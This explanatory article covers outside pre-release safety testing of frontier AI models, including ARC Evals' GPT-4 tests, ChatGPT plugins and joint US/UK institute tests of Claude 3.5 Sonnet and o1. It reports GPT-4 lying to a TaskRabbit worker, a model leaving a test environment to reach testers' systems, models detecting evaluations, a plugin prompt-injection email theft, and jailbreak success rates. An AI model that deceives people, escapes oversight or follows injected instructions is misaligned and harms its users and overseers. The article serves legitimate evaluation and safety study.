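# Outside safety testing of AI models before release, and how often it is repeated

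## Who tests AI models before release, and what they test for

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities before release, and since 2022 some have let outsiders run tests as well. These systems are called frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before the company releases it. A third-party evaluator is a tester from outside that company, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a private firm. Most of these testers check whether a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or by escaping human oversight when it works alone.

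Nearly all of this testing depends on the company's consent. Companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) promised "internal and external red-teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than the company's best existing one. Under that wording, a company could add tools to a model already on sale without having to test it again.

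What an outside test can show depends on what the company lets the tester see and try, and the result may not stay valid once the company changes the model or gives it new tools. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, described an evaluation as a snapshot in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), and said the science was still too young for a test to certify a system as safe. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warned that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

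### From training to release

A company first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. A company may have many checkpoints of a model it later sells under one name, and their abilities and behavior differ somewhat.

A company's staff can start using a model before anyone outside has access. The company may then release it to selected customers before general release, when the public can use it through an app or a programming interface (API). Some companies also publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. At release, the company usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the company's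 own tests and sometimes those of outsiders.

Outside testing usually takes place between the end of the main training and general release. Brundage and colleagues found that outside testers rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch, so a model may already be in use inside the company before they see it. Testing just before release comes too late to prevent harm from that internal use. This gap has become more important. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A month later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in Britain's approach.

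### The testers

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. It began testing models before release within months of its founding, and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge the institute highly effective but see its reliance on companies' goodwill as a weakness.

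The American counterpart has had three names. It was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, also in November 2023, according to the encyclopaedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the centre, now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Under voluntary agreements with developers, the centre leads unclassified tests of abilities that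 bear on national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also tests models from developers that have not signed agreements, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that it evaluated in April 2026, according to NIST.

METR and Apollo Research are non-profits. METR is best known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo for studying whether models deceive the people they work for. Private specialists focus on narrower areas. Irregular works on hacking and SecureBio on biological risks, while FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break through the protections companies put on their models.

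Companies benefit from agreeing to outside testing. Joint testing by the British and American institutes has found safety problems that developers fixed before release, Brundage and colleagues note, and outside testing can improve a company's public standing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, credited OpenAI's lead in risk assessment partly to its "diverse engagement with external testing". But testers who depend on a company's goodwill for access, and sometimes for money, have a reason not to offend it. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes this point forcefully and argues for much deeper access. Some of its many authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from such access, but these authors are also among the few people who know how the arrangements work in practice.

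### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do. To test hacking skills, testers may use a "capture the flag" exercise, in which they hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system and ask the model to find it. A program checks the answer, so testers can run many exercises at different levels of difficulty. For biology and chemistry, they may use written questions, or compare how well people perform a harmless stand-in task with the model's help versus with only an internet search. These comparisons come closest to real use, but they take so long that no tester can run them for every risk.

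The AI Security Institute planned its work in tiers, starting with automated tests that take a few days to run. Surprising or worrying results lead to a week or two of manual work, and a large jump in ability leads to several weeks of expert red-teaming. The plan's weakness is that a model that scores poorly on the automated tests for some accidental reason may never get a closer look. The institute called it an open question how far the quick tests can replace the slow ones.

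A propensity test looks at what a model tends to do unprompted. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute described a hacking exercise that staff had mistakenly made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat. Eventually it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but nobody had asked it to leave the exercise, and a capability score would have shown only that it failed to solve the task.

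Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse, and a safeguard test measures how well they work. Testers pose as malicious users and look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to give forbidden answers. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Most safeguard tests focus on a single system and give less attention to attackers who split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts.

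The three kinds of test call for different versions of the model. Capability testers want the safeguards off, because refusals get in the way. A safeguard test is of little use unless the tester attacks the same protections that customers will meet. A propensity test needs realistic conditions, which are becoming harder to create. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model could tell that it was being tested in 80 percent of cases, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but it mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. When a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

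### What the company lets the tester see

Specialists classify a tester's access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and read outputs, white-box access lets the tester examine the model's inner workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) and *Frontier AI Auditing* both use these terms, but they set different boundaries between the categories.

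| What the company provides | What it lets the tester do | Label in Charnock and colleagues | Label in Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interface for inputs and outputs | Question the model as a customer would | Black-box | Black-box |
| A "helpful-only" version, without refusal training | Measure ability without refusals | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| The model's written reasoning | Tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance from real inability | Black-box | Grey-box |
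| Further training on the tester's own data | Bring out hidden abilities | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
| Weights and internal activity | Inspect and alter the model's workings | White-box | White-box |
| Company records, such as training data and internal test results | Check the company's claims | A separate scale, "model information" | Outside-the-box |

Readers can learn little from a report of "grey-box access" unless they know what the company gave the testers. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it produces while working towards an answer.

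Testers who have only the plain interface can miss rare dangerous answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no dangerous ones. A tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. Access to the model's internal activity can also reveal abilities that testers would miss by questioning alone.

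Companies have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or, in the worst case, help someone reconstruct the model, and each added safeguard against this takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably contain these risks, for instance by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a restricted interface. At the start of 2026, most outside testers had only black-box access. The deepest access arrangements known to Brundage and colleagues included helpful-only versions of the models, some of the models' written reasoning, a few internal documents and one staff interview.

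### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal (a text window through which programmers control a computer). Software called a scaffold makes this possible by passing the model's commands to the tools, returning the results, keeping a memory of earlier steps and letting the model try again after an error. The same model can score very differently with a different scaffold, so a test of an agent always measures the model and scaffold together.

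Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. They reword instructions, adjust settings, train the model further on the subject of the test, get round its safeguards or build it a better scaffold. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester did not find the way to bring it out. A low score is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of the model's ability than to a measurement of it. In 2024 the AI Security Institute acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could. Scores can also come out too high if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for the test, so the institute keeps two separate sets of tasks.

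### Why the tested model may differ from the released one

To get test results before launch, a company has to give testers a model it is still working on. UK AISI's alignment tests in 2025, for example, included a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Longer testing gives the developer more time to change the model, and Charnock and colleagues warn that after several weeks the tested version may be too different from the one customers get. UK AISI has considered accepting this difference and doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available early and similar enough to the final product, though it had no settled definition of "similar enough".

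An AI product can change even when the model's weights stay the same. The company may add filters, rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or connect the model to the web. According to Brundage and colleagues, providers have updated models in the middle of a test, and at busy times have substituted weaker or compressed versions without notice. Outside testers often have no way to check for such changes.

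Companies keep changing models after release, often without giving outsiders early access for a new assessment. In its 2024 paper, the AI Security Institute said it thought another test was worthwhile when a model overtook the previous best, during training or after launch, or when a released system changed significantly. Examples of such changes were a link to web search or other software, a longer memory for text, and a service that lets customers train the model further. The institute also included advances made by others, because a new agent framework or a newly discovered jailbreak can make a model more dangerous even if its developer has changed nothing.

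## GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023: an early outside test, followed by new tools

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By the end of that month, OpenAI had begun giving it a web browser and a way to run code, and an independent programmer had published software that ran it in a loop without a person prompting each step. Outsiders had tested the model for months before the release. One group, ARC Evals, had examined what it could do on its own. ARC Evals was then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later became METR. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but its testers left a detailed record of what they did, including how much they helped the model.

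### The expert red team

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published with the model. More than 50 took part, with expertise in chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education, healthcare, economics, disinformation and fairness. OpenAI acknowledged that the group leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the Financial Times. Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours testing over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, 50 people would have worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, which is at most about one person's working year.

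The experts tested GPT-4 in rounds, trying early versions and then later ones with some safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model. Lauren Kahn, who examined how GPT-4 might help with cyberattacks on military systems, found that its answers became considerably safer over the period. Roya Pakzad, who tested it in English and Farsi, still found stereotypes about marginalised groups in later versions. OpenAI ran its own adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company thanked about 40 red teamers by name and noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its deployment plans.

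At least one of the experts gave GPT-4 tools. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, told Murgia that he had connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. GPT-4 suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. In the system card, OpenAI described a milder demonstration that started from a leukaemia drug. GPT-4 searched the literature, proposed similar compounds and checked whether a supplier sold them. The tester ordered one. The supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home.

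OpenAI therefore had evidence before the release that tools changed what GPT-4 could do. The system card also recommended testing powerful AI systems together with the tools, people and organisations around them.

### What ARC Evals tested

ARC Evals wanted to know whether GPT-4 could keep itself running and spread without human help, which the team called autonomous replication. GPT-4 would have to earn money, set up copies of itself on other computers and make itself harder to shut down.

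ARC Evals wrote a scaffold that let GPT-4 run code, reason in writing before it acted, and delegate parts of a job to copies of itself. The team then considered whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could gain resources and multiply. It tried GPT-4 on separate pieces of the problem:

- conducting a phishing attack, which tricks a particular person into giving up a password
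- installing an open-source language model on a new server
- making a sensible high-level plan that took account of its own weak points
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people for small jobs through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace.

ARC Evals found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI published no scores for the individual tasks, but Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, described GPT-4's failed phishing attempts in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview. She said GPT-4 could list the steps of a phishing campaign but took them in the wrong order, sending the email before it had built the website the email linked to.

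The ARC Evals team sometimes helped GPT-4 by choosing the most promising of several outputs or correcting a made-up fact, to see whether the model would succeed without that mistake. According to Barnes, this was partly a substitute for fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), because ARC Evals did not have the access needed to fine-tune the model. If a model fails even with this help, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than if it fails alone.

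ARC Evals also never had the final version of GPT-4 before release. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and that weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the released model's risky abilities. OpenAI published this statement when it released GPT-4, so it knew at launch that the test was unfinished.

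### The CAPTCHA episode

The test became famous for one exchange. According to OpenAI's short summary, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. Vice reported that GPT-4 had tricked a real person to get what it wanted.

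*The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' fuller account, shows that the testers arranged much of this. They told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the resulting pages in text.

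Within this arrangement, GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker and explained the job in the chat. The worker created the account, but the login page then showed another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed passing it to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced that idea with new reasoning, pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved the puzzle. The login page then showed another one, but before GPT-4 sent it on, the worker asked half-jokingly whether "Mary" was a robot.

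The researcher did not intervene at this point. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning, which the worker could not see, that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Nobody had told it to lie, although the false name had already presented it as a person. The worker solved the second puzzle, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip before returning to the login page. By then the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the run, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

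The story is better remembered than these details. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) mentions the "heavy human scaffolding" but still concludes that GPT-4 was "fully capable of getting humans to do things for it". A single assisted run with one worker cannot support such a broad conclusion, but it does show that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie, without being prompted to lie, when the truth would have hindered its task. ARC Evals had allowed hints to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach, and gave no such help in its next study.

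### Plugins and Auto-GPT

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced a set of add-on tools on 23 March, nine days after GPT-4's release. OpenAI had built two of them itself, a browser that could fetch web pages but not submit forms, and a code interpreter that ran programs in a closed environment without internet access. Twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack, offered plugins that connected ChatGPT to their own services. OpenAI first gave access to a small number of developers and paying subscribers.

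OpenAI reported that it had red-teamed plugins "both internally and with external collaborators". The testers found that plugins without safeguards could send spam and fraudulent email, bypass safety restrictions and carry out prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in a web page or other outside text as if the user had given them. OpenAI did not name the collaborators or give any figures.

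There appears to be no published report by an outside tester on GPT-4 with plugins before their launch. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the system cards in which OpenAI had by then described outside red-teaming of its models. The list includes GPT-4, its image-reading version and three later systems, but not plugins. Yet the paper names access to new tools, such as running code, as one situation where outside red-teaming is particularly valuable.

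Members of the GPT-4 red team were uneasy about the new connections. Dan Hendrycks told Murgia that AI needed much more robust safety evaluations before people let it "wield the power of the internet". Heather Frase argued that testing had to continue after launch because systems behave differently in real use. In May 2023 Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher, demonstrated one of the attacks that OpenAI's testers had warned about before launch. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison described how ChatGPT used one plugin to read a web page containing hidden instructions, then followed them by fetching the user's latest emails through a second plugin and sending the data to an outside address. The safeguards did not stop the attack when a user combined these two plugins.

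Some additions to GPT-4 were outside OpenAI's control. In late March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards launched Auto-GPT, a free program that used GPT-4 through its programming interface. According to VentureBeat, it gave the model internet access and a memory, and called it repeatedly so that a person did not have to prompt each action. A similar program, BabyAGI, appeared within days. Neither program changed the model's weights, but Fortune (2023) described how such software turned a model that "normally just outputs words" into an assistant that could act across the internet.

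Richards told the ARC Evals team that the system card's description of their evaluations had inspired his project. The team thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, since programmers had already developed another agent framework, LangChain, independently.

Tom's Hardware tried two of the new agents, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, and could not find one practical task that they did well. No published outside safety test from that spring seems to cover either program. The closest substitute is a study that ARC Evals published in August 2023, which tested similar agents that ARC Evals had built itself.

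### Testing the released version

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave the same 12 tasks to four agents, three using GPT-4 and one using Anthropic's Claude. The easiest task was to find a password in a computer's files. One of the hardest was to phish for a real student's university login. The student had consented, and researchers intercepted the emails.

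| Version of GPT-4 | What the scaffold provided | Tasks completed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release | Running code, web browsing, delegating to copies | 1 |
| Released | Running code | 2 |
| Released | Running code, web browsing, delegating to copies | 4 |

The best agent found the password, made a phone call through an online service, listed the most-read BBC articles and looked up an election result on Wikipedia. It failed all the harder tasks. In the phishing task, it researched the wrong person, built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that all four agents were far from able to replicate on their own. In *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, an independent programmer describes building another agent and reproducing results from the study.

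The released model completed three more tasks than the version ARC Evals had received before launch, with nearly the same scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning, meant to make a model helpful and harmless, may also have made it a better agent. But the released version could also take in much more text at once, about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) compared with roughly 6,000 words, and the study did not separate the two effects. The extra tools also seem to have helped, because the released model completed four tasks when it could browse and delegate and two when it could not. Each agent tried each task only once, though, and the team had developed its browsing tool partly on the BBC task. The numbers are too small to show how much the newer model or the extra tools helped.

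In this study, ARC Evals tested the released model, five months after launch, but still did not fine-tune it. OpenAI had said both steps were needed. Kinniment and colleagues also did not use the versions of GPT-4 that supported plugins, which they thought would plausibly make more capable agents.

Another test for autonomous replication before the plugin launch would probably have given the same result. ARC Evals had expected a browser to arrive soon and had used a person in place of one. That person could fill in forms and press buttons, which OpenAI's own browsing plugin could not do, so the early test had already covered part of what plugins added. This is a good argument for testing a model with the tools it is likely to get, because the result stays useful for longer. Barnes thought this approach had a limit, because tools were improving so quickly that a model's abilities might be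 very different within a year even if its developer did nothing. She suggested that developers predict how much new tools would improve their models, and that evaluators test more often if the predictions turned out too low.

The email attack became possible because plugins connected ChatGPT to private accounts and untrusted web pages at the same time. A test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself to a server would not have revealed that risk. When a model gains a tool, asking what new harm the tool makes possible may be more useful than repeating the old test.

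Because GPT-4 was a weak agent, the outdated test did little harm. ARC Evals could underestimate the released version by three tasks out of 12 and still be right that it was far from replicating. With a model close to a dangerous threshold, an error of that size could lead to the wrong conclusion. The case also doesn't show whether OpenAI would have delayed a release or withdrawn a tool because of a bad result, since ARC Evals never gave it one.

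## Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024: joint tests by the US and UK institutes

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at Downing Street. They agreed to let the British government test their companies' latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The British and American institutes first published detailed joint results from such tests in late 2024, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

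### The promise of early access

Sunak announced the deal in June 2023 as "early or priority access" to models, but his officials were still working out what that meant. They asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request once they realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned. The companies agreed not to log the tests. Some researchers had worried that a company that could see the tests might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The testers kept classified information out of the models. TIME explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because designing experiments takes the same skill for both.

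At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, described a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. The UK Government's written statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), promised less. In it, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, recognised the importance of working with governments on testing. The statement called for tests both before and after deployment, but no company committed to handing over a particular model, and the text did not specify what should prompt a test after deployment.

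In spring 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute access to its models before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American regulations. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the story in its newsletter, where readers questioned in the comments whether the companies had ever made a firm commitment. Nobody could point to one in writing. The companies seem to have fallen short of what Sunak announced, but the Bletchley statement was too vague for them to have broken it.

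The institute's chair was more positive in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that May, describing "real engagement" from the leading companies. He mentioned only one frontier model that the institute had tested before deployment, probably Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra early and found no significant new risks. Access widened in August, when the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

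### How the institutes divided the work

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI described a "limited period of access" before release but gave no dates. US AISI signed its agreement with Anthropic in August, so it probably ran its tests between then and the launch. The institutes were equally vague about when they tested o1.

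Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and results.

| Area | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set about laboratory research | Results not published |
| Hacking | 40 challenges from Cybench, a public collection | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | Nine tasks from MLAgentBench, which asks a model to improve another model | 14 groups of tasks in software, machine learning and general reasoning |
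| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | Four jailbreaks | Four jailbreaks, one of them aimed at agents |

For comparison, the institutes ran many of the same tests on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison group.

The institutes tested a pre-release version of Sonnet and warned that an updated version might give different results. The difference between the tested and public versions mattered more for o1, because the institutes had an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public one (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). This early version also made mistakes when calling tools or formatting answers, so staff rewrote their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors.

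In October 2024 the AI Security Institute listed the access it needed for good tests: a helpful-only model alongside the one customers would get, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to fine-tune the model, and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff. Neither joint report describes any fine-tuning. US AISI did have a helpful-only version of Sonnet, which it used to grade other answers because an ordinary model might refuse to read them.

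Because testing periods are short, the British institute prepares its tests before it receives a model. Staff write down the methods, the comparisons they will make and the kinds of conclusion they expect to report, and reviewers approve the plan. Staff leave only the final prompts and settings until the model arrives. Planning in advance also makes it harder to choose a favourable way of presenting the results afterwards.

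### A hacking test, step by step

In one of UK AISI's private challenges, DNS Cache Poisoning, the model had to attack a simulated network. Computers use a directory called DNS to turn a web address into the numerical address of a machine, and they store recent answers in a cache. The model had to plant a false answer in the cache to send visitors to a different machine. UK AISI rated the networking part of the task at "apprentice" level, which it defined as one to three years of professional experience.

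For this and the other agent tests, the institutes used a simple loop:

1. The scaffold sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far.
2. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action.
3. The scaffold turned the proposal into a command, ran it on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record.
4. The loop repeated until the model submitted the flag or ran out of steps.

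The hacking agent could use a command line, run Python programs, edit files and reverse-engineer compiled software. UK AISI gave it ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Real attackers can often tell immediately whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't, so this measure is closer to their situation than a single attempt would be.

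Sonnet failed all ten attempts at the DNS challenge. A researcher then worked alongside it to see how much help it needed, as ARC Evals had done with GPT-4. Sonnet found all the devices on the network and, once it understood the task, made a correct plan, but it still couldn't carry the plan out. This kind of follow-up distinguishes a model that is one step short of success from one that can't start the task, although both score zero on the automated test.

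### The scores

The figures below are percentages. The ± figures are standard errors, which the institutes calculated from how much scores varied between tasks. On the machine-learning tasks, a score of 0 matches a basic starting solution and 100 matches the best human result.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking challenges, average per attempt | 26.5 ± 6.6 | 25.8 ± 6.5 | 34.5 ± 7.1 | 29.8 ± 6.9 |
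| UK hacking tasks, non-expert level, ten attempts | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
| UK hacking tasks, apprentice level, ten attempts | 36 | 29 | 36 or 46 | 46 |
| US machine-learning tasks | 57 ± 7 | 46 ± 5 | 48 ± 4 | 49 ± 7 |
| UK software tasks | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

The institutes' summaries disagree with their detailed results on two scores. The apprentice score for o1 is 46 percent in one and 36 in the other, and the best comparison score for Sonnet's machine-learning test is 48 in one and 46 in the other.

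Most of the gaps between models are too small to mean much. UK AISI had 14 apprentice-level tasks when it tested Sonnet, so a lead of 36 percent to 29 percent was a difference of one task, five against four. o1's strongest result was on the US institute's hacking challenges, where it solved 45 percent with ten attempts at each, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison models. It solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three more in cryptography. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also reviewed records of the attempts.

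None of the models solved any challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. That limit no longer holds. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

In its biology tests, US AISI asked Sonnet 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, both with and without Python software for analysing them. Sonnet scored well below human experts without the software and slightly above them with it. The same software had no clear effect on its scores on 33 questions about cloning DNA. US AISI concluded that where tools raise scores, tests that include them give a more accurate picture of benefits and risks, because users often have similar tools.

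US AISI also asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score to about the level of human experts. But when staff removed the answer choices from some of the sequence questions, o1 and most of the other models generally did worse, so part of their success had come from ruling out wrong options. All these questions concerned ordinary laboratory research, and US AISI said it was uncertain what the scores meant for real-world risk.

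### The same model scored differently a month later

US AISI ran the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its machine-learning tasks for both reports. The model was unchanged, but the model's average score fell from 46 percent in the first report to 30 percent in the second. The second set of results leaves out one task, predicting house prices, but without that task the first average would still have been 44 percent.

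The model was the same dated version, so the likely causes are chance and changes to the test. For the second report, US AISI gave models ten attempts instead of five, allowed up to 100 messages per attempt instead of 60, and limited how long their tools could run in total. The upgraded Sonnet's score on these tasks fell too, from 57 percent to 49, while its apprentice-level hacking score rose from 36 percent to 46. A retest needs to include the old version under the new conditions, as the institutes did here, because otherwise a change in the test can look like a change in the model.

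### A safeguard test, step by step

UK AISI had already used a publicly known technique to develop a jailbreak against the June version of Sonnet, and it applied the same prompt unchanged to the upgraded model. Some of the harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection, and the rest came from a private set about crimes such as fraud, which the institute had written in consultation with the Home Office. Another language model judged whether each answer gave real help. Staff checked samples of the answers marked as helpful and agreed with those judgments more than 90 percent of the time.

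On the HarmBench requests, the jailbreak worked 98.7 percent of the time against the old Sonnet and 77.8 percent against the new one. With five attempts at each request, UK AISI got the new model to help with 97.8 percent of them. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, which would limit their value to an attacker, so staff also tested this one on difficult but harmless science questions. The model's score fell only from 60.6 percent to 60.1.

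The lower success rate on a single attempt does not prove that Anthropic had improved the safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI pointed out that a jailbreak tuned to one model usually works best on that model. Of two other public attacks, one worked better against the new Sonnet than the old, and the other worked much worse.

UK AISI also tried a simple jailbreak on Sonnet acting as an agent, with simulated tools and harmful tasks such as fraud and cybercrime. Sonnet complied with 12.9 percent of the requests without the jailbreak and 84.4 percent with it. US AISI tried four jailbreaks in ordinary chat and graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. At least half the answers scored 4 or 5 with each jailbreak, while 98 percent scored 1 without any. In the institutes' joint report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, UK AISI concluded that attackers could routinely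 get round the safeguards it had tested, and both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

Rerunning an old jailbreak on a new version of a model takes little work because the prompt already exists, so it is a good first check after any update. If the attack fails, that shows only that this particular attack no longer works. The institutes did not publish a safeguard test of o1. Their copy lacked some of the planned protections, so testing it would have shown little about the protections in the version customers would use.

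### Limits of time and elicitation

The institutes had limited time for testing, and they expected users to find better ways of working with both models and more ways around Sonnet's safeguards. They also spent far less on each task than a person would be paid to do it. More attempts, more steps or a better scaffold could therefore have raised the scores.

UK AISI used only one type of agent for its hacking tests. While testing Sonnet, it repaired a faulty Python tool and corrected how it told the agent the target machine's name, and the scores went up. Without those repairs, it would have blamed the model for failures caused by the test. Raising the limit from 50 messages to 100 added less than one percentage point to Sonnet's score on the American hacking challenges. But o1 was still solving new challenges at the point where the other models had levelled off, so it might have solved more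 with a higher limit.

The tool-calling faults in the early version of o1 make its scores even harder to interpret. In one group of tasks, which required noticing when a tool was giving wrong results, o1 solved 24 percent, while o1-preview, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, solved 73 percent. A problem with the version under test seems more likely than a real loss of ability on that scale. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. UK AISI also said it could not judge the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

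In the Sonnet report, the institutes said they planned more extensive tests after deployment, where their agreements with the companies allowed them. The new Sonnet scores in the o1 report came from the released model, but the institutes ran those tests to compare it with o1 and did not repeat the safeguard tests.

### Computer use

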